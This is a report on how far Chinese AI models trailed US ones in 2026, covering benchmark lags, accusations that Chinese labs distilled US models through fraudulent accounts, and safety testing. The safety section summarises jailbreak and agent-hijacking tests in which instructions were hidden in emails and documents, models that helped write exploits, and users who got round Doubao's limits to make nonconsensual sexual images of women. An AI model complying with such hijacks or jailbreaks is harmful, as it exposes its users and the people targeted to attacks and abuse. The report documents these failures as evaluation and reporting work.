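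FActScore breaks a long answer into separate claims and checks each one. More than a quarter of the claims from ByteDance's Doubao failed the check, compared with fewer than a tenth of each US model's. For most users this is a more serious weakness than lacking the knowledge to answer, because a false claim in a fluent paragraph is easy to miss. A search tool would help with missing knowledge, but only if the model uses it when its confidence is low.

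Doubao's results on long texts depended on the kind of task. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must repeat the answer to a particular one. Doubao was 35 points behind GPT-5.2 on this test, but Opus 4.5 did almost as badly. Doubao was also well behind on Graphwalks, which requires following many steps through a list of links. It was level with GPT-5.2 on LongBench v2, where the questions are about the content of documents.

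Results from ByteDance's smaller models make these numbers look less certain. Lite beat Pro by almost 14 points on Graphwalks. On MRCR, Mini came within 3 points of Pro, while Lite trailed Pro by 20. Pro may have made avoidable mistakes, such as reasoning too briefly, that have little to do with how well it can read.

### How to compute a lag in months

A lag in months usually answers the question of how long ago the best US models were as good as a given Chinese model is now:

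lag = Chinese model's release date − date when a US model first reached the same score

scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to reach today's best US model, is a forecast and much less certain.

The calculation needs one scale for models that took different tests. The research group Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and CAISI has a similar scale. Both rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for school exams. A student who solves hard questions gets more credit than one who solves easy ones, and a question counts as hard if only strong students solve it. In CAISI's version:

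probability that model i solves task j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch uses whole benchmarks rather than single tasks, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

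CAISI scales its scores so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. It gave GPT-5.5 1260 points and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, illustrates the lag. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 148.2, which falls between Grok 4 (147.4, released July 9, 2025) and GPT-5 (150.0, released August 7, 2025). The US frontier therefore passed K2.5's level between those two dates, 5.7 to 6.6 months before K2.5 came out.

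Another method divides the gap in points by the usual pace of progress. When K2.5 came out, the best US model was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 6-point gap corresponds to about 5.1 months.

The table applies the simplest version, counting from the first US model with a higher score, to five Chinese models in Epoch's data.

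| Chinese model | Release (2026) | ECI | First US model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5 | February 11 | 146.6 | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 9.9 months |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 16 | 146.1 | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 10.1 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025) | 5.0 months |

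The last two rows show that a small difference in score can change the measured lag a lot. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points apart and came out within two weeks of each other, but their lags differ by three months. The US frontier hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025, so a score just below GPT-5's corresponds to August, while a slightly higher one corresponds to mid-November.

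The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6. Its lag would be more than nine months at the bottom of that range and zero at the top, where it would score slightly above GPT-5.2 Pro's central estimate. The ranges for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 overlap almost completely, and the Intelligence Index ranks the two in the opposite order, so the table does not reliably show that Zhipu was four months behind Moonshot.

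### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model at each time, 2023 to January 2026 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| scaling01, using ECI | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

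Epoch AI also points out that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Its more optimistic figure, a lag of four months since January 2026, compares open models with closed ones. Because most of the best open models are Chinese, people sometimes quote it as the lag between the two countries. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that the lag was three months in Epoch's previous count, in October 2025.

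Epoch's page gives the average gap between open and closed models as 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the usual pace. The best US score recently rose by that much in only about five months, from about 150 in mid-November to more than 158 in late April. This faster progress at the frontier probably explains the mismatch.

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4-Pro was close to the US models on well-known public tests, scoring 90 percent on GPQA Diamond compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.6. It was much further behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of hacking skills, and a programming test that CAISI had never published.

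This could mean that DeepSeek trained its model with the public tests in mind, or that the older tests have become too easy for any model to stand out. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in an American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could pick which results to report.

scaling01's two estimates for Kimi K3 show the same effect with a single model and a single method. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two US models that were both less than six weeks old. On the ECI, which gives more credit for hard problems such as FrontierMath, a preliminary score of 155.5 put it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, from February and March.

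All these figures compare public releases, so scaling01 thinks they understate the US lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, and the company gave it only to selected organizations. US companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 guesses could add another month. The argument assumes that Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, which is hard to check from outside.

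### From V4 to Kimi K3

V4-Pro, released three months after Kimi K2.5, scored about 200 points higher on CAISI's scale, according to Hong in Digital Today. That difference would roughly triple the odds of solving a task. US models were also improving, and V4-Pro was still about eight months behind the US frontier.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's new model had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may partly reflect a change in the tests. The July results include no abstract reasoning tests, and one such test, ARC-AGI-2, had been among V4-Pro's weakest areas.

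On the ECI, the lag fell from about six months for Kimi K2.5 to five for both K2.6 and K3, a change within the margin of error. Yet when K3 appeared on July 16, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had "reset the AI race overnight." Axios relied on Arena's rankings, where K3 was ahead of Fable 5 in front-end code and Opus 4.8 in general text, the kinds of comparison in which Chinese models look best. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* observed that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so K3 was about as good as anyone should have expected.

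scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would need until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, eleven months after its announcement. The same method has Chinese models overtaking US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 and never doing so on the ECI. Both forecasts simply extend past trends, and a single large model from either country could upset them.

### The gap in late 2026

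News reports often give the gap as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

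These percentage gaps come from different tests and can't be converted into a lag in months. The gap between the same two models can vary widely from test to test. V4-Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2. Gaps also tend to shrink as a test gets older, because the leading models approach the maximum score.

In August, the updated DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, ITHome reported. It cost an average of $0.06 per task, one thirty-ninth as much as Opus 5. Artificial Analysis had revised the index since February, so V4-Pro's 10-point gap with Opus 5 isn't directly comparable with GLM-5's earlier 3-point gap. MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both scored 47 in December. Because of the revision, that doesn't mean they are worse than GLM-5, and their rank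 behind eleven closed models is more informative than their score.

US models still tend to score higher on new tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work, and an agent passes only if it meets 95 percent of the requirements. Anthropic accounts for most of the US lead, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The best Chinese model, Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6 percent of the time, and Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max never passed.

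Neither Epoch nor CAISI appears to have published an overall lag for the Chinese flagships of October to December. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives a headline figure of up to nine months and attributes the lag to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Together with the summer's estimates, this suggests a lag of roughly five to nine months in general ability. The lag is probably shorter for everyday coding and office work, where the best Chinese models have come closest to US ones.

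## Accusations that Chinese labs copied US models' outputs

In February 2026, while the new Chinese models were coming out, OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese labs of training on US models' outputs without permission. In September, three US security agencies called such copying the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The accusers have given good reasons to believe that Chinese labs collected outputs on a large scale, but they have published very little about how much this improved the models.

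### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student reads a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and training makes the teacher's next token more likely. It does this by reducing the loss:

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σₜ log pₜ

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's t-th token. A token adds 2.3 to the total before averaging if that probability is 10 percent, but only 0.2 if it is 80 percent.

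This method needs only the teacher's text. When Zhipu distilled earlier versions of GLM-5 into the final one, it also had the probability the teacher assigned to each token.

Developers can train a model on a fairly small number of another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

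A teacher can also invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable, but US companies hide some of it. Google, for example, usually shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning.

Skills that are fully visible in a model's answers, such as how an agent breaks up a coding task, should transfer well. Broad knowledge is harder to transfer because the student model learns only from the questions the teacher model was asked. According to AsiaOne, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Answers also reveal little about the teacher model's design. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 can't have gotten their sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long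 texts, from copying answers.

Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek lets anyone train on R1's outputs. But OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. A rival that ignores these terms may be breaking a contract even though distillation itself is legal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls unauthorized distillation effectively a form of intellectual property theft.

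### What the US companies alleged in February

On February 12, the day Zhipu and MiniMax released their models, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US labs (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It also described networks of unauthorized resellers.

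The evidence in press reports of the memo is about how DeepSeek employees got access. It doesn't show how many answers they collected or what effect those answers had on any DeepSeek model.

Google published its own report the same day. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it noticed the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and named no Chinese lab. Mahmood (2026) nevertheless cited the report in written testimony to the Select Committee as evidence that Google and other US companies had accused Chinese ones.

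Anthropic gave the most detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three labs.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
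| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the labs had used resellers and spread their requests across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

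The MiniMax case is the strongest because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't say which MiniMax model was in training.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. But labs also query rivals' models for ordinary reasons such as benchmark tests. If an agent makes 100 requests per task, three runs of SWE-bench Verified would take 150,000 requests. Anthropic says the requests it counted followed patterns unlike normal use, but outsiders can't check this without the records.

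Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

### What the US government alleged later

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. He didn't explain how the government knew. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, five weeks before K3 came out. That is too short to train a model of K3's size, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stages of training. Those stages can still make a large difference, particularly to agent work.

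On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and lists many of the models involved. The agencies estimate that these companies took billions of tokens from US models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

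Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among a dozen US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5's outputs for a later V3 model, such as V3.2, but in that case the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, and using its outputs is much less serious than getting around limits on access to Claude.

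### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's questions about K3 before it published its article.

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the September advisory the next day. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, the ministry had said that many US companies distilled Chinese models. US companies may do this, but Chinese developers often allow it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

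Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, also complained that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory describes methods, targets and dates, but it contains no records that an outsider could examine. Anthropic said it was publishing its findings to make the evidence available, but it published only a summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic also stand to gain from the accusations, since they compete with these labs, which often charge much less. Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip sales to China, a policy it already supported. It said that Chinese labs' rapid progress made the limits look ineffective, but that much of that progress came from US models. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason to want independent checks.

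Johnson also objected that US companies built their own models largely by collecting other people's work from the internet, often without consent or payment. This weakens the companies' moral case but is irrelevant to whether Chinese labs copied their models' outputs.

### Choosing problems with US models

Zhipu's technical report on GLM-5 describes a different use of US models. Zhipu selected reinforcement learning problems that were mostly too hard for GLM-4.7 but that stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

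For this purpose, Zhipu needed to know only whether a US model had solved each problem. The US models therefore influenced which problems Zhipu used to train GLM-5, but Zhipu didn't need to train it on their solutions. Using the US models this way may still have broken a US company's terms, depending on whether sorting problems counts as using outputs to develop a competing model.

The GLM-5 report doesn't rule out copying at another stage. But Anthropic didn't accuse Zhipu in its February statement, and the September advisory says Zhipu distilled GPT-5.5, which is newer than GLM-5.

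### Whether distillation explains the models' quality

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official's position depends on four claims:

1. The labs collected large numbers of outputs from US models.
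2. They used those outputs to train the models they released.
3. This training made the models much better.
4. Without it, the labs would have made much less progress.

There is good evidence that the labs collected outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic described similar behavior, and some Chinese researchers have reported the practice themselves. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. An independent auditor with access to the US companies' records could check the scale of the collection.

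The Alibaba paper also shows that some of this material went into training, but there is less evidence for the flagships of February 2026. None of the labs has published full records of its training data, which would settle the matter. A similar writing style doesn't prove copying, because a model can pick up a chatbot's style from web pages that quote it. As a defense, the US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could also provide better evidence, because a distinctive alteration that later appeared in a Chinese model would be hard to explain without copying.

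Measuring how much copying helps a model would require training two versions that differ only in whether they learn from US models' outputs. Only the labs could do this at full scale. Outsiders can look for signs of copying, such as high scores on familiar tests and low scores on new kinds of puzzles, but a model trained heavily on familiar tasks would show the same pattern without copying.

ByteDance is the most useful case for judging how much the labs needed distillation. Neither Anthropic's February statement nor the September advisory names it, and its founder reportedly opposes distillation. Yet Doubao 2.0 was about as good as the other Chinese models on many tests, which suggests a Chinese company could reach that level without large-scale copying. But ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot or Zhipu, and it admitted that Doubao was well behind Claude in coding, one of the skills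 the other labs allegedly tried to copy. It may also have distilled US models without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's newer defenses may provide another test of whether distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent and banned tens of thousands of accounts. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, it should slow. Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 and MiniMax M4 all came out within about two months of the change, which is too soon to tell. The labs can also keep using answers they already have, or turn to other US models.

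### The response in Washington and Beijing

The Select Committee published an investigation into Chinese chip smuggling and distillation on April 16. A week later, Kratsios issued a White House memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The memo's plan focused on sharing information and coordinating defenses with companies. Lawfare called it "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese labs. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the State Department also sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

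In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

China's government encourages distillation at home because small, cheap models are easier to use in factories. Eight agencies backed it in a January policy on AI in manufacturing. The government documents Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to distill American models. In September, the Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

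Members of Congress have proposed several measures:

- **The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act** passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.
- **A defense bill in the Senate** would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It would also cover models that others substantially derive from them, including by distillation.
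- **A bipartisan bill** from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

None of these appears to have become law by early December. Another option is the Entity List, which restricts what US companies can sell to the foreign companies on it. Zhipu is already on the list, but as of mid-October the government hadn't added any company for distillation, according to Zhou. White House adviser David Sacks has suggested that better defenses at AI companies could make government action less urgent.

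On November 16, the administration restricted remote access to advanced US chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule could make it harder for Chinese labs to train large models on the answers they collect, though it doesn't ban distillation. Four days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities taken from American models, and recommended penalizing the companies responsible.

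## Safety testing and misuse of the new models

There is little public evidence about how safe the February models were at release. MiniMax published no safety tests with M2.5, and the most detailed outside tests cover later models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In the most serious misuse reported over the holiday, people used Doubao to make sexual images of women they knew.

### What the companies published

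US companies usually release a major model with a system card that describes its safety tests as well as its abilities. Anthropic's February 5 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers how the model handled harmful requests, whether it deceived people, and how much it could help with biological weapons or hacking.

MiniMax's model card for M2.5 covers coding, web search, office work, speed and cost, but reports no safety tests. Zhipu was still publishing little about safety in June. CAISI noted that the company gave no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents.

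Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence from before June 3. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The table shows seven of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
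| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Zhipu | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |

The risk assessment grade depends on whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, runs trials of how much its models help people do harm, and lets outsiders test them before release. All three Chinese companies failed, but Zhipu and Alibaba did better on current harms, a category that includes scores on public safety benchmarks. Both finished ahead of xAI overall.

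These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. If Alibaba tested for dangerous abilities and kept the results private, it could get the same F as a company that ran no tests. The experts did credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

None of the three had published a safety framework, which sets out the risks a company looks for and how it will respond. The index criticizes them for leaving the most extreme risks to the government, calling this "complete passivity". Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, which made four of the eight models in the release calendar, aren't in the index.

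### Anonymous results from a Chinese state tester

China has its own safety tests, but the published results are of limited use for choosing a model. On February 10, two days before GLM-5 and M2.5 came out, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new version of its safety benchmark. The new version added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

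CAICT's first results of 2026 covered only agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing malicious tasks. It is unclear when CAICT will publish results for the new tests of deception and loss of control.

CAICT usually doesn't name the models in its results. In July 2025, it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, one was in the safest category, three were low risk and nine were medium risk. That leaves two with a worse rating, but customers can't tell which models they are.

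### How GLM-5.2 handled dangerous requests

CAISI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of any of the February models. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released four months after GLM-5, is the closest substitute.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters and tested the US models with their developers' filters on. This makes it hard to compare the models themselves, but it reflects how people can use them, because anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters, while OpenAI and Anthropic customers can't remove the companies' filters.

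Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In others, CAISI tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in the material it read.

| Test | What CAISI did | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | Made 30 openly malicious requests, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Writing exploits (code that attacks a software flaw) | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
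| Sensitive biology questions | Asked a private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than US models but less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with known attacks | Hid public attacks in emails, calendar events and documents | Was never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Used a program to search for attacks that work on each model | Resisted longer than other open models but not as long as closed US ones |

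The two hacking results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds mainly to how a request is worded. It usually refused when the user stated a malicious purpose but cooperated when the work looked like an ordinary technical task. This problem is hard for any developer to solve, because security engineers also write exploits to test their own systems.

The danger depends partly on the model's skill. On the full exploit test, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, all with their filters disabled so that CAISI could measure their full ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

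The biology results are harder to interpret because CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong answers would look more dangerous than it is. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

CAISI's assessment doesn't cover deception or political censorship.

### Other outside tests

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July. At the time, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading US models. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits or offensive operations.

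Moonshot later took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, removing hacking data before releasing the weights. This should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the hacking ability back has to supply the missing knowledge.

The security company F5 (2026) tested M2.5 itself. M2.5 scored 86.44 in April and 57.09 in May on F5's security index, where higher is better. A general change in the test probably doesn't explain the drop, because MiniMax's older M2 stayed within a 6.5-point range over four months. Published weights also don't change by themselves. F5 may have used new attacks that happened to work well on M2.5, or the service running the model may have changed its settings. Either way, one month's score is weak evidence of how secure the model is.

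Two broader studies came slightly too early to cover most of the February models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes only models available by January 31. Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of six models, including Qwen3-VL, which is from the generation before Qwen3.5.

Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (AI Safety in China).

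### Why open weights are harder to make safe

A company that keeps its weights closed can filter requests and replies, ban accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. With open weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the filters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that they can also train the model further to bypass its built-in safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its GLM-5.2 results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

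A release is also irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes. The Hugging Face page for MiniMax's M2.5 showed about 605,000 downloads in one month. If MiniMax found a serious danger and deleted the files, the existing copies would still work. Hardware costs keep some people from running a model as large as GLM-5, but a well-funded group could rent the chips.

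These arguments show that an open model is harder to control, but they don't measure how much harm it adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each release with the tools people already have. If a new model can only do what those tools already do cheaply, it adds little risk.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, so people could already download models with similar knowledge. OpenAI still concluded that its release could add new biological risks.

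A comparison on release day can miss later harm, because people keep improving an open model after they download it. It can also miss a large increase in danger over a series of releases, because each model may pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

The framework suggests light checks for models well below the best closed models and standard tests for models that match them. The February models would be hard to place because M2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on one coding test, but Chinese models were months behind on others. A developer could choose whichever comparison led to less testing.

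### The case for openness

Open weights also have large benefits. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that companies can adapt a model and run it without sending their data to the developer. Open models are cheap to use, and researchers can repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model. For many users, these advantages outweigh a small difference in quality.

Open weights also help with safety testing. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Zhipu. Outside testers can't run Doubao 2.0 on their own servers, and ByteDance could change the model behind its API after a test.

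The Chinese government has so far accepted the risks of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* argues that officials can't have considered releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably dangerous. Open models have also put Chinese technology into products around the world.

That attitude may be changing. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, cites a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. China introduced new AI export controls in the fall, but AI Safety in China said in late October that the controls would not end open-weight releases. Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, making the model available before publishing its weights.

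Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent center to assess the risks of open models. They think regulating such models isn't urgent yet but could quickly become so if the models' abilities jump. They also say China lacks adequate ways to assess the models' risks and track how they spread.

### Sexual images made with Doubao

On February 16, Lunar New Year's Eve, the feminist media collective Nora published an investigation on WeChat that found users could easily get around the chatbot Doubao's limits on sexual images, ChinaTalk reported. Telegram channels were full of explicit images that users had made of female relatives and acquaintances, and some people were selling prompts on Chinese shopping sites.

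Nora called this a large-scale "digital public shaming" of ordinary women, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Digital public shaming’*. ChinaTalk wrote that Doubao had apparently become the preferred tool in China for making such images. This may be partly due to Doubao's popularity rather than unusually weak limits. Nora published its findings a few days after ByteDance released Doubao 2.0, so many of the images probably came from earlier versions.

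ChinaTalk considers such images a clear violation of China's rules on deep synthesis and generative AI. The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, cover AI-altered faces and voices, among other things. Companies that offer face editing must tell users to get the consent of the person shown. The generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, require companies that discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and report it. ByteDance therefore has legal duties in addition to those of its users.

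Nora says the researchers complained repeatedly to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and never got a reply. ByteDance didn't respond to them or to the South China Morning Post. The company runs Doubao on its own servers, so it could tighten the limits for all users at once, as it did when it suspended some of Seedance's voice features.

Police have acted against AI pornography since then, though it is unclear whether Doubao was involved. On April 11, the Ministry of Public Security said that police in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, had detained eight people suspected of using AI to make and distribute pornography. The investigation began after a comics fan reported several accounts in an online group, according to The Straits Times' *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI in China* (2026).

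Later that month, the Cyberspace Administration acted against three other ByteDance apps, but for missing AI labels. A label does little to help a woman whose family and colleagues have seen a fake sexual image of her. AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department by mid-October, though it is unclear whether the department deals with such images. As of early December, neither ByteDance nor the regulator appears to have responded publicly to Nora's findings.

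## Prices, revenue and users after the releases

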